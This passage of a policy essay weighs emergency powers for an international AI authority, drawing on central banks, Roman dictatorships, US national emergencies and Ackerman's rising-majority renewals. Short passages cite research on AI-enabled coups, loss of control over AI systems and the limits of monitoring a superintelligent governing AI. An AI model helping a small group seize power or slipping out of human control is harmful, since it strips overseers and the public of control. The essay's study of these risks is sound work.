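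The model also assumes that the government can choose the banker's preferences and set exactly the right cost for an override. *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees* (Mihov and Sibert, 2002) calls this assumption implausible. People must also believe that the government would intervene in a real crisis and only then. British law lets the Treasury instruct the Bank of England for a limited period in "extreme economic circumstances", but people are unlikely to agree on what counts as extreme, and an opportunistic government could exploit the disagreement.

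Mihov and Sibert would rather rely on appointments than on an override. In their model, two policy makers with overlapping terms set inflation together. Some policy makers always vote for zero inflation, others would inflate if they could get away with it, and the public cannot tell them apart. A newcomer of the second type has a reason to vote for zero inflation to build a reputation, but is less likely to do so when a shock is large. The committee therefore tends to keep inflation low in normal times and to respond in extraordinary ones.

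An AI authority could copy this with a board whose members serve staggered terms and publish their votes. The wide body would then exercise much of its control through appointments. But concern for reputation might also lead a new official to stop models too readily to look decisive, especially if nobody can later prove that a model was safe.

Renewal votes give the members control only if the measure ends when they cannot agree. Suppose 40 of 100 members want to keep an emergency measure, 40 want to end it and 20 stay away. The measure continues if it lasts until 51 members vote to cancel it, but ends if it lapses unless 51 vote to renew it. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman would also require a larger majority for each successive renewal.

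### How much the saved time is worth

Suppose an agency needs 24 hours to detect a danger, the members need 720 hours (30 days) to agree on a response, and companies need 12 hours to carry it out. A standing authority could make the same decision in 6 hours.

Vote of the members: 24 + 720 + 12 = 756 hours

Standing authority: 24 + 6 + 12 = 42 hours

The response arrives 18 times sooner, after 42 hours. Detection and execution take most of that time, so even an instant decision would only cut the total to 36 hours.

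The value of saving time depends on how long the harm takes to unfold. Suppose, for simplicity, that the harm builds up evenly from the start and stops as soon as the response takes effect.

| Time until the harm is complete | Share prevented by a 756-hour response | Share prevented by a 42-hour response |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0% | 0% |
| 7 days | 0% | 75% |
| 30 days | 0% | 94% |
| 1 year | 91% | over 99% |

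Advance delegation makes the largest difference to harm that unfolds over days or weeks. It doesn't help with harm that is complete within the first day, before anyone detects it. If the harm takes a year, the assembly could prevent most of it without delegation.

Slow detection narrows that range. If detection took 11 days, as it did at OpenAI in July 2026, delegation would cut the response time from 996 hours to 282, but even the faster response would come too late for a danger that does all its harm within a week.

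The 12 hours for execution may also be optimistic. In a pilot study of AI crises, Mengesha and colleagues rated whether governments would need each of 13 capabilities, such as the ability to contain a deployed model. Some scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system needed 12 of the 13, with no substitutes, so the whole response could fail if one were missing. They treat these numbers as illustrative because they rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list. Still, an authority would gain very little from being able to decide in six hours if it had no technical means of containing a model.

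### Prior approval as a rival answer

Some proposals would avoid the need for fast decisions by forbidding risky activity until a regulator approves it. If a company needs permission to start a dangerous training run, a slow vote delays the run without endangering the public. The regulator also doesn't have to define an emergency, because anyone who wants to go ahead has to justify doing so.

A draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, sets out a version of this. Its rules depend on how many basic arithmetic operations, or FLOP, a developer uses to train a model:

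- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, states would ban training. Two thirds of an executive council could authorise exceptions for particular kinds of activity.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, an international agency would have to receive a report before training began. It could extend its review, but 30 days of silence would count as approval.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers could train models without oversight from the agency.

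Delay by the regulator is therefore safe only above the upper limit, because in the middle band a run is approved if the agency is too busy to answer.

Prior approval also does nothing about a model that is already in use, a stolen copy or a developer who ignores the ban. The draft treaty partly addresses this by letting the agency pause a reported training run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. That is itself a pre-authorized emergency power, with a holder, a permitted action and a rather loose trigger. Even a developer who obeys the limit on computing power might produce something dangerous. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving models while the limit stayed fixed.

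The same paper notes that broad restrictions would forgo some of AI's benefits, so most proposals would eventually lift them. States would have to agree on when to do so, and some people see the lack of agreement as a barrier to any treaty. A temporary emergency measure reduces this problem, because the members only have to decide whether one danger has passed.

Prior approval fails most clearly when a crisis calls for deploying a defence. Suppose attackers are using AI to break into hospitals' systems, and a company could train a model to find and repair the flaws they exploit. If the training needed more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the company would have to wait for a two-thirds vote of the council. If the vote took 30 days, the attackers could keep exploiting the flaws during that time.

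Medicine faced a similar conflict during the AIDS crisis of the 1980s. The usual caution about untested drugs made sense for patients who had time, but it could deny dying patients their only chance. Honig recounts that activists protested against the US drug regulator because these patients could not wait for the normal research process to produce a cure. The activists demanded access to the clinical trials and eventually won a voice in how researchers ran them.

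A treaty could combine the two answers by requiring prior approval for the most dangerous training and giving a standing authority two emergency powers, one to stop an activity and one to permit a defence. The power to permit would need its own limits because, unlike a mistaken pause, the release of a model can't be reversed once people have downloaded it. The authority could restrict permission to named users for a few weeks, on computers that the developer controls. But it would then be choosing which hospitals and countries got the defence first, and many members might care more about that choice than about an order to stop.

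## The case that emergency powers hand control back to a few

If 193 countries agree on an emergency mandate and a board of five people uses it, those five people make the most important decision. Critics of delegation think this brings back the control by a few that supporters of wider decision rights wanted to end. They doubt that the countries keep much control by writing the mandate, choosing the board and voting on renewals. They expect the board to interpret any vague wording in its own favour during a crisis, and the countries to then renew its measures out of habit or fear.

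Most of the evidence for this worry concerns national governments. A president usually has an army, a party and a large budget, so these cases may overstate the danger from a small technical office that has none of them.

### Who decides that there is an emergency

The German jurist Carl Schmitt wrote in *Political Theology* (1922) that "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He used "the exception" to mean a crisis so severe that the normal rules give way. Schmitt thought that no law could list such crises in advance or settle how to respond to them. Somebody therefore has to decide when one has begun, and that person holds the real power, however the constitution divides power in normal times.

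Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933, and Ackerman writes in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that fascist thinkers like him used the idea of emergency powers "as a battering ram against liberal democracy". But Schmitt's argument can be hard to answer even for someone who hates its conclusion. Applied to AI, it implies that the wide body governs only until the first serious crisis, because whoever judges that the trigger condition is met controls what follows.

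Two American law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, are almost as doubtful about legal limits. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that legislatures and courts can do little to restrain a president in a crisis because they act late, know less than the executive, and fear being blamed for obstructing a response that turns out to have been necessary. This doesn't worry Posner and Vermeule much because they think elections and public opinion restrain the president instead. An international AI authority would have no voters, so their reassurance doesn't apply to it.

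Oren Gross, another legal scholar, would rather keep emergency powers out of the law altogether. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he suggests that officials facing an extreme crisis may do better to break the law openly and then ask the public to ratify what they did or punish them for it. This would leave no legal precedent for a later government to exploit. Ackerman objects that officials who have come to see lawbreaking as a virtue may go on to stir up fear and rule arbitrarily and permanently. Gross's approach has a further problem for AI, because if no institution had a lawful emergency power, the governments able to act alone would be the ones to break the rules, and those are the same few governments that the speed objection favours.

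The article *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* calls people like Gross extralegalists, and contrasts them with legalists, who put constraints on emergency powers. *The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) distinguishes two models legalists can choose from, a constitutional model descended from ancient Rome and a legislative model in which parliament delegates special powers by ordinary statute. Established democracies now mostly use statutes, which are easier to correct than a constitution but also easier to pass in a hurry and then leave in place.

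An AI treaty would also have to either set out the emergency power in its own text or let the assembly grant it by vote. Rome and the United States provide long records of the two models.

### The Roman dictatorship

In a crisis, the Senate of the Roman Republic could propose that the consuls, the two chief executives, appoint a dictator. The appointing consul could not choose himself, so he had a good reason to refuse unless the danger was real. The dictator had vast military and police powers for up to six months, with no renewal. He still depended on the Senate for money and could not judge civil cases or start an offensive war.

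Ackerman counts about ninety Roman dictators over three hundred years. None of them broke the six-month limit or used his powers to name a successor when his term ended. On this evidence, Schmitt was wrong to think that one person must decide both whether there is an emergency and how to respond. For those three centuries, the Senate judged that there was an emergency, a consul chose the dictator, and the dictator acted, and none of them could do all three.

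The Roman dictatorship fell out of use after 202 BC. Sulla revived it without a time limit in 82 BC, after his army had taken Rome. He later stepped down, but Julius Caesar, who had also won a civil war, became dictator for life in 44 BC. By then the Senate could not refuse a general whose soldiers were loyal to him. The old six-month limit had worked among aristocrats who had roughly equal power and expected to take turns in office.

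An AI authority without soldiers could hardly seize power as Sulla did. It might be more able to if it controlled something its members could not do without, such as the data centres that run their hospitals and banks. A mandate to order companies to stop a model is safer in this respect than a mandate to take over the computers.

Ackerman opposes reviving the Roman system for modern states because it would replace an experienced prime minister with a temporary dictator just when experience mattered most. That objection has less force against an AI authority, which would not displace anybody. A treaty could let a panel of scientists declare the emergency and a separate duty officer use the powers. The extra step would take time, but if an authority needed 42 hours to respond and the panel added three, the delay would be a small loss unless the danger was spreading very fast.

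### The National Emergencies Act

The US Congress did not separate the two roles when it passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976. The president both declares the emergency and uses the powers, and the act leaves it to other laws to define what those powers are. It relies on three controls, which Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) sets out:

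- The president must send Congress a proclamation, publish it and name the laws under which the government will act.
- The emergency ends after one year unless the president publishes a notice that it continues.
- Congress can end it at any time.

Under the original act, a majority of both houses could end an emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court removed this power when it ruled such "legislative vetoes" unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case. The president can now veto a resolution to end an emergency, and Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, calls the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto effectively insurmountable. If all 100 senators vote, a president needs the support of only 34 to keep an emergency going.

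In 2019 Congress tried to end an emergency that Donald Trump had declared to get money for a wall on the Mexican border. Both houses passed a resolution to end it, the Senate by 59 to 41, but Trump vetoed it. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two thirds, and the emergency continued.

The annual sunset has been weak too, because the person who holds the power also signs the renewal. Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists what became of each emergency up to June 2026. Presidents declared the first 33 between November 1979 and September 2001:

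| What happened to the first 33 emergencies | Number |
|---|---|
| A president revoked or terminated it | 22 |
| Presidents have kept renewing it | 9 |
| It expired because nobody renewed it | 1 |
| It seems that nobody ever ended or renewed it | 1 |

The emergency that expired concerned Russian uranium. It lapsed in 2013, a year after Barack Obama declared a new one protecting the same property. An emergency over Iranian oil technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because Trump renewed it late. Congress ended none of the 33. It did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but with President Biden's signature and only about a month before he planned to end it himself.

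The oldest national emergency still active in the United States dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Iran freed the hostages in 1981, but every president since Jimmy Carter has renewed the emergency (Little, 2025), so the country has been in some state of emergency ever since. In September 2026, Trump renewed the emergency declared after the September 11 attacks for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, 2026). Around 40 emergencies were active when he returned to office in January 2025, and The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives a later total of 48. On 26 August 2026, he declared another to secure the country's bulk-power system (White House, 2026).

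These totals make the record look somewhat worse than it is. Most of the long-lived emergencies provide the legal basis for sanctions, such as freezes on the property of a foreign government or a drug trafficker. Presidents renew them because they want to keep the sanctions, and Congress has mostly been content to let them.

U.S. presidents used to declare emergencies for domestic purposes only rarely. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, finds only five declarations before 2019 that did not involve economic sanctions law, and all five followed sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. Goitein dates the change to the border wall declaration. By Diamond's count, Trump's second administration issued about as many non-sanctions emergency orders in its first year as any earlier president this century did in their entire time in office. This count is rough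 because it includes every order or proclamation that contains the word "emergency", but the increase is large.

On his first day back in office, Trump declared an energy emergency, saying the country produced too little energy. Federal agencies then used the declaration to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews, while the administration tried to block new wind farms. Diamond takes this as a sign that the shortage was a pretext. The act doesn't define an emergency, so it gives no standard for testing the claim, and courts often leave the question to politicians.

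For more than forty years, presidents mostly restrained themselves even though the law did little to constrain them. An AI treaty that let the same authority declare and renew emergencies would depend on similar self-restraint.

### The ruling on emergency tariffs

Courts have been better at limiting what a president may do in an emergency than at deciding whether there is one. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block, prohibit or regulate foreign transactions after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the act to impose tariffs. The rate on most Chinese goods changed several times within weeks and reached 145%.

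The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on 20 February 2026 that the act does not authorise tariffs. The act lists what a president may do, and tariffs are not on the list. The government argued that the power to "regulate" imports covers them. The majority replied that tariffs are a form of tax, and that Congress delegates the power to impose them only explicitly and with limits.

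Chief Justice Roberts went further in a passage that only two other justices joined. He wrote that, on the government's reading, a declaration that no court can review would permit unlimited tariffs, and only a veto-proof majority in Congress could stop them. He quoted Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

The ruling came about a year after the first of the tariffs and did not overturn the emergency declarations. Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* describes how Trump dropped tariffs on countries that supplied oil to Cuba but kept the Cuban emergency in force. The case supports giving an AI mandate a short, specific list of permitted actions. A judge who knows little about AI can tell that an order to delete a model's weights is not on a list that allows only a 72-hour pause, but would struggle to say whether the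 model was dangerous enough to justify the pause.

But a year is too long for a company under a 72-hour order. The order would end before a court ruled, so the ruling could only compensate the company and deter future misuse. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, puts more hope in Congress and urges it to start limiting the president's emergency powers now.

### Emergency powers across countries

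The United States is one country with an unusual constitution, but *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt with Mahdi Khesali, covers many. They compiled 853 declarations of emergency and judged 115, about 13%, to be unlawful. Autocracies broke their own constitutions more often than democracies did, and emergencies over political turmoil were more often unlawful than those over natural disasters. Among 97 emergencies that followed domestic events, the risk of illegality was higher where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency.

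The pandemic reversed part of this pattern. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that stronger rule of law was associated with a higher risk. Perhaps governments bound by more rules were more likely to break some when acting quickly. But more permissive emergency provisions were also associated with more unlawful behaviour, so looser rules did not bring better compliance.

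Both results count against giving an AI authority a long list of triggers, but they don't show that declaring an emergency should be as hard as possible. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *State of Emergency* (2024) reports that governments declare more emergencies over natural disasters where declaring is easy, but not more over political turmoil. Making declarations harder might therefore mainly discourage those with the most innocent causes.

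They also tested whether stronger emergency powers save lives. They scored constitutions between 0 and 1 on six points. Three concern how easily a government can declare an emergency: who declares it, who must consent and on what grounds. The others concern what the government gains, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the press. They then applied a regression to natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, with up to 1,511 observations, each covering one country in one year. In outline:

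log of deaths = a + b × log of people affected + c × emergency powers + other factors

The other factors included income, population and the type of government. If emergency powers reduced deaths, c should be negative. It was positive for the powers a government gained, meaning that among disasters that affected similar numbers of people, more people died where the constitution gave the government more emergency powers. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the link. The ease of declaring an emergency made no clear difference on average. In earthquakes and floods, however, more people died where declaring one was easy, and at the extreme the estimates imply that about 15% of those affected were killed.

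Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that governments use disasters as a pretext for other aims. Their results leave room for doubt, because the link between emergency powers and deaths was the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency. If using the powers caused the deaths, a declaration should have made a difference. States that give themselves large emergency powers may also be bad at disaster relief.

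Even so, the study undermines the assumption that more power means a better response. The book accepts that emergencies can greatly reduce reaction times, and *State of Emergency* adds that they are highly prone to political misuse for the same reason. An AI authority might avoid the worst of this, since it would have no parliament to dissolve or newspapers to censor.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

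Ackerman accepts that governments need extra powers after a terrorist attack and that they tend to keep those powers too long. He proposes making each renewal harder than the last. The executive may act alone for one week, or two if the legislature is not sitting. A simple majority can then extend the emergency for two or three months. Further two-month extensions require 60%, then 70%, then 80% of the votes.

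The table shows how this works in a body of 193 members, the size of the UN General Assembly. The assumptions are that the authority first acts alone for two weeks, the first extension lasts two months, and the percentages are of all members, so an absence counts as a vote against.

| Period | Share needed | Votes needed | Members who can end it by not voting for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two weeks | None | 0 | None |
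| Next two months | Majority | 97 | 97 |
| Next two months | 60% | 116 | 78 |
| Next two months | 70% | 136 | 58 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 155 | 39 |

Ackerman expects the rule to change behaviour well before the required majority reaches 80%. A president who will soon need opposition votes has a reason to use the powers mildly. Legislators afraid of looking weak can vote for the emergency twice and then oppose it, using their earlier votes to answer that charge. By contrast, a US president can renew the Iranian emergency of 1979 every year with a signature. Under Ackerman's rule, that emergency would have needed more than 270 separate votes by now, nearly all of them requiring 80% support.

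Ackerman would also give opposition parties the majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all documents, because a government that needs its opponents' votes has a strong motive to hide its mistakes from them. An AI treaty might similarly give countries without frontier developers most of the seats on an oversight committee. Those countries would probably be harder to persuade that an order aimed at another country's company was necessary, or that it had to stay secret.

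South Africa has adopted a simpler version. A simple majority of its parliament can approve an emergency for up to 21 days and extend it once for up to three months. Every later extension needs 60% of the members. Ackerman welcomes this but points out that the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats in 1999, or 66.5%, enough to renew an emergency indefinitely without any opposition votes. In a body of 193 states, a large and stable bloc could do the same at 60%, which is why the threshold keeps rising to 80%.

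The rule's obvious drawback is that it could end a measure that is still needed. Suppose that 185 of the 193 members at first support a block on a stolen AI model, and that a tenth of the remaining supporters drop out at each later vote. Support falls to about 167, then 150, then 135. The measure passes the first three votes but fails the fourth, after six and a half months, with 70% of the members still in favour and whether or not the model is still dangerous.

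Members might also drop out for reasons other than doubting the danger. At the 80% stage, a powerful state whose company wants the order lifted has to win over only 38 others, some of which may depend on it for trade or loans. A state with no view either way could ask for a favour in return for its vote. This is the hold-out problem that Buchanan and Tullock described, and the members delegated the decision in order to avoid it.

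Ackerman knows that a danger can outlast a time limit. He criticises Poland's constitution, which allows ninety days and one extension of sixty, because it ends the emergency even if the danger continues, which tempts officials to break the law. Under his own plan, an overwhelming majority can always extend the emergency, and he expects one to form if attacks continue. But this works only if public support lasts as long as the danger. Bombings hold the public's attention, but a stolen model that nobody has misused for five months may not, even though the copies still exist. Polio is another persistent danger, and the WHO has kept an emergency in force over it since 2014.

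A more technical difficulty arises after an emergency ends. To stop a government from declaring a new one straight away, Ackerman would lower the required majority as slowly as it rose. If a block on one model lapsed at the 80% stage and a different agent began to spread a month later, the authority could act alone for two weeks but would then need 155 votes. To avoid this, the treaty would have to require a separate count for each danger, and somebody would have to decide whether the second danger was really new.

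The members could also turn a lasting measure into an ordinary rule. If the block on the stolen model is still needed after six months, they could pass a general ban on running stolen frontier models, which would no longer depend on the authority's discretion. A majority might abuse this by relabelling its emergency orders as ordinary rules. Requiring ordinary rules to apply to every developer would make that harder, because a majority could not then use one to keep a single company shut.

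### A power to stop models is also a power over rivals

An authority that stops one company's model helps that company's competitors. If a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a 72-hour pause would hardly affect its lead. But a pause that the members approve and then renew once under Ackerman's schedule could last four and a half months and put the rival in front. Competitors would therefore have a reason to report one another's models, and governments to report those of foreign companies. Some of these reports would be true, so the authority could not ignore them.

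In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026), Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that the US government's existing power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. An official who can switch off a model could threaten to do so because of its answers about an election. The company might then change the answers without ever receiving an order, so there would be no decision to review.

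Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a more extreme danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In the past, people planning a coup needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and the coup could fail if enough of them refused. AI systems that could do their work might remove this protection. Davidson and colleagues identify exclusive access, where a small group controls AI far more capable than anyone else's, as one of the main risk factors.

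An emergency power could reduce or increase the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power. The authority might stop a group that was secretly preparing to do so. But if it stopped every leading developer except one, it would give that developer exclusive access to frontier AI, and the people who ran it would have an interest in prolonging the emergency. Competition between several strong developers protects against this, and a stop order suspends some of that competition.

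Members may also be unable to tell whether the authority is right. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, observes that delegation to bodies such as central banks works because those who delegate power can monitor the body, assess its performance and take the power back. Rost is mainly concerned with a superintelligent AI that governs, where the gap in understanding would be radical. A human authority would create a smaller gap, but most member states would still have few experts who could check its claim that an unreleased model was dangerous. They would depend on evidence from the authority, the companies or the countries where the companies are based. If all the evidence comes from two countries, those countries have a great deal of influence over the result, even if every member has one vote.

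Some of this power comes from choosing which models to stop, and the mandate could limit it by requiring the authority to stop every model with the same dangerous ability. In June 2026 the US order covered only Anthropic's two models, although Anthropic found that other models could carry out the attack that had prompted the order. Equal treatment would make it harder to single out a rival, but it would also shut down more hospitals' and companies' systems each time. The authority might therefore hesitate over a danger it would have dealt with quickly in a single model.

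The mandate could also bar the authority from running the models it stops or giving them to anyone else. The authority could then take a capability away from one group for a few days, but could not acquire the capability itself or choose who got it next. This restriction would also rule out an emergency power to release a defensive model to selected users. Members who wanted both the power to stop models and the power to release them could give these to separate offices, so the people who ordered a model's shutdown would have no say in who received its replacement.

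## How fast central banks have used their emergency powers

Central banks have long been quick to use emergency powers that legislatures granted years earlier. In September 2008 the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) offered $85 billion to a failing insurer less than five days after learning how short of cash it was. But the Fed can create the dollars a bank needs, whereas an AI authority would usually have to order a company to switch off its computers.

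### Bank runs and Bagehot's rule

A bank lets customers withdraw their deposits at any time but lends most of the money out for years. Suppose a bank owes depositors $100 million and holds $10 million in cash and $95 million in good loans, so its assets exceed its debts by $5 million. One day depositors withdraw $20 million. The bank pays out all its cash and has to sell loans to raise the other $10 million. If buyers in a panic pay only 60 cents on the dollar, it must sell $16.7 million of loans. That leaves it with $78.3 million of loans and $80 million of deposits, so a bank that was sound is now insolvent. Depositors who expect this have a reason to withdraw first, even if they trust the bank's loans.

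A central bank can prevent this by lending the bank $10 million and taking some of the loans as collateral. The bank then sells nothing, and its assets are still worth $5 million more than it owes, minus the interest it pays the central bank.

Walter Bagehot's *Lombard Street* (1873) gave the classic advice on emergency lending, now called Bagehot's rule. As the economist Perry Mehrling summarizes it, a central bank should lend freely in a panic, but at a high rate and against collateral that would be considered sound in calmer times. Lending freely ends the panic because depositors no longer need to rush to withdraw their money. Collateral protects the central bank if the borrower fails. The high rate encourages banks to repay once they can borrow more cheaply elsewhere.

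Bignon, Flandreau and Ugolini found in *Bagehot for beginners* that the Bank of England moved gradually towards free lending after 1847 and was already practising it when Bagehot recommended it. He could therefore draw on what had worked in real panics. Anyone who writes a mandate for an AI authority today has far less experience to draw on.

### Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act

The Fed can lend to banks on an ordinary day through its discount window. To lend more widely, it needs section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress added in 1932. The power now works as follows:

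1. The Fed's Board of Governors finds that circumstances are "unusual and exigent", a phrase in the U.S. Code that Congress left undefined.
2. At least five of the seven governors vote for the lending.
3. The Treasury secretary approves the programme.
4. A regional Reserve Bank lends to solvent borrowers, after obtaining evidence that they cannot get adequate credit from other banks.
5. The Fed reports to Congress within seven days and then every 30 days.
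6. The programme closes to new loans after a year unless the governors and the Treasury secretary renew it.

The Federal Reserve's *Emergency Credit* describes an exception to the second step. If fewer than five governors are available, as few as two can approve a loan. The Fed used this exception on 14 March 2008, when it lent to the investment bank Bear Stearns. One of the five serving governors was travelling, so the other four approved the loan. An AI treaty that requires a quorum would need a similar rule for nights and holidays.

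Section 13(3) has a vague trigger, but the Fed made no loans under it between 1936 and 2008. US presidents, by contrast, have kept some national emergencies going for decades under a law that also leaves its trigger undefined. One likely reason for the difference is that section 13(3) allows the Fed only to lend.

Congress tightened the power in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the Fed had used it to rescue individual companies. The act required the Treasury's approval and restricted the lending to broad-based programmes for solvent firms. The Fed's first draft of the detailed rule defined "broad-based" simply by repeating the act (Federal Reserve, 2015). After critics objected, the Fed told Senator David Vitter in a letter that it had changed the definition (Federal Reserve, 2015). The final rule requires a programme to cover at least five firms (Carrier Management, 2015) and to charge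 an interest rate above the normal market level (Meinert, 2015), as Bagehot advised.

Congress does not appear to have amended section 13(3) in 2025 or 2026. In February 2026 the House passed the *Bringing the Discount Window into the 21st Century Act*, but the bill only requires a review of the Fed's ordinary lending to banks.

### Lehman and AIG in September 2008

Two large American firms, the investment bank Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG, ran out of cash in the same week. Lehman had lost heavily on property. AIG had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage debt, and it had to hand over more collateral as that debt lost value.

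| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 12 September | AIG warns the Fed that it is running short of cash. Officials call in the heads of the big banks to find a buyer for Lehman. |
| Sunday 14 September | The British bank Barclays drops out as a buyer for Lehman. |
| Monday 15 September, about 1:45 a.m. | Lehman files for bankruptcy with debts of $613 billion. |
| Monday evening | Rating agencies downgrade AIG, which now owes its trading partners billions more in collateral. |
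| Tuesday 16 September, 9 p.m. | The Fed announces a loan to AIG of up to $85 billion. |

The AIG loan came about 43 hours after Lehman filed for bankruptcy and roughly a day after the downgrades. The Fed charged interest 8.5 percentage points above a standard market rate, and the government took a 79.9% stake in the company. The rescue later grew to $182 billion in commitments from the Fed and the Treasury. By the end of 2012, they had recovered all the money they paid out, plus about $23 billion.

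The Fed had the same legal power on both days, so granting a power in advance does not ensure that an authority will use it. Fed officials said they could not lend to Lehman because it lacked enough collateral. After going through the firm's accounts, the economist Laurence Ball argued in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018) that the Fed could have lent. He thinks Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, largely made the decision and feared the anger that another bailout would cause. An AI authority might hesitate for similar reasons if an earlier stop order had been unpopular.

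The courts reviewed the AIG rescue too late to affect it. In June 2015 a federal judge ruled that the Fed had no right to take AIG's shares, but awarded the shareholders nothing because the company would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court threw out their claim in 2017. Congress acted sooner, but still took 22 months to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, which would bar the Fed from making the AIG loan today.

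### Announcing and lending in March 2020

When the pandemic reached the United States, investors rushed to sell almost everything for cash. The Fed announced its first two emergency programmes on 17 March 2020 and several more over the next few weeks. Lending took longer to start.

| What the Fed would fund | Announced | First lending | Announced limit | Approximate peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities dealers | 17 March | 3 days later | None | Over $30 billion |
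| Short-term company debt | 17 March | 4 weeks later | None | $4 billion |
| Company bonds | 23 March | 7 weeks later | $750 billion | $14 billion |
| States and cities | 9 April | 8 weeks later | $500 billion | $6 billion |
| Medium-sized businesses | 9 April | 3 months later | $600 billion | $17 billion |

The delays mattered less for companies that could sell bonds. Soon after the announcement of 23 March, bond prices began to recover and companies were again selling bonds to ordinary investors. Investors no longer had to fear being stuck with the bonds, because they knew the Fed could buy them. Medium-sized businesses, which mostly don't sell bonds, had to wait for the actual loans.

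Announcing that an authority intends to shut down an AI agent would not slow the agent down, and might prompt the people running it to make copies. The quick response of March 2020 is therefore a poor guide to how fast an AI authority could get results. The weeks the Fed needed to set up unfamiliar programmes may be a better one. The Fed could lend to securities dealers within three days largely because it had run a similar programme in 2008.

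Later that year, the elected government took back part of the power. On 19 November Steven Mnuchin, the Treasury secretary, refused to extend several programmes past the end of December, arguing that Congress had meant them to end then. The Fed said publicly that it would rather keep them all. This made Mnuchin's decision politically harder, as the penalty for an override does in Lohmann's model, but he went ahead.

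Some of the oversight has lasted far longer than the emergency. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Reports to Congress Pursuant to Section 13(3)* (2026) include a May 2026 update on loans from a pandemic programme that supported small businesses.

### The bank run of March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank announced on the evening of Wednesday 8 March 2023 that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed new capital. On Thursday customers withdrew $42 billion, many of them by phone or computer. The bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion on Friday. The two amounts together were about 85% of its deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday morning, less than two days after the announcement.

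Regulators then had a weekend to keep the panic from spreading. At about 6:15 p.m. on Sunday, the Treasury, the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation promised that all customers of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which had also failed, would get all their money, including any above the normal insurance limit of $250,000 per customer. The Fed also created a new lending programme under section 13(3), with up to $25 billion from the Treasury to cover losses. By Wednesday, banks had borrowed about $12 billion from the programme and more than ten times as much through the ordinary discount window.

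Preparing a national response took a little over two days, which would be very fast for a legislature but was too slow for Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had not tested its ability to borrow from the discount window in 2022 and had too little collateral ready there, according to the Fed's April 2023 review. The Fed's supervisors knew about many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them, and 31 of their criticisms were unresolved when it failed.

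The new programme also departed from Bagehot's rule. The Fed accepted government bonds as collateral at face value, even if their market price had fallen to 80% of it. It linked the interest rate on the loans to market forecasts, and by January 2024 banks could borrow at about 4.9% and deposit the money back at the Fed at 5.4%. A bank that did this with $1 billion would make about $5 million a year. The Fed raised the rate that month and stopped making new loans in March 2024, when the programme reached its one-year limit.

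### The overnight sale of Banco Popular

The European Union offers a closer example of many countries delegating to a small board. After the 2008 crisis, it created the Single Resolution Board, which decides what to do with large failing banks in the countries that share a banking supervisor. The board can cancel shareholders' stakes and sell a bank without their consent, but it does not lend to banks. Its power resembles an order to stop an AI model more than the Fed's emergency lending does.

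The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 806/2014* (2014) sets out the procedure. The European Central Bank normally decides whether a bank is failing or likely to fail. The board then has to find that no private solution would work in time and that acting is in the public interest. It sends its plan to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which has 24 hours to approve it or object. Within the first 12 hours, the Commission can ask the Council, where the member states' governments vote, to reject the plan as contrary to the public interest. The Council decides by simple majority, and its *Decision 2016/228* (2016) allows it to vote in writing without a meeting.

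The board first used this power on Banco Popular, Spain's sixth-largest banking group, which had assets of about €147 billion according to the Single Resolution Board. The EU General Court's *Algebris (UK) and Anchorage Capital Group v Commission* (2022) gives the times:

| 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 May | The board hires Deloitte to value the bank. |
| 3 June | The board tells Spain's resolution authority to look for a buyer. |
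| 5 June | The bank twice asks for emergency cash. The Bank of Spain provides some of it, then says it cannot provide more. |
| 6 June | The European Central Bank finds that the bank is failing or likely to fail. |
| 7 June, 3:12 a.m. | Banco Santander, a larger Spanish bank, offers €1. |
| 7 June, 5:13 a.m. | The board sends its plan to the Commission. |
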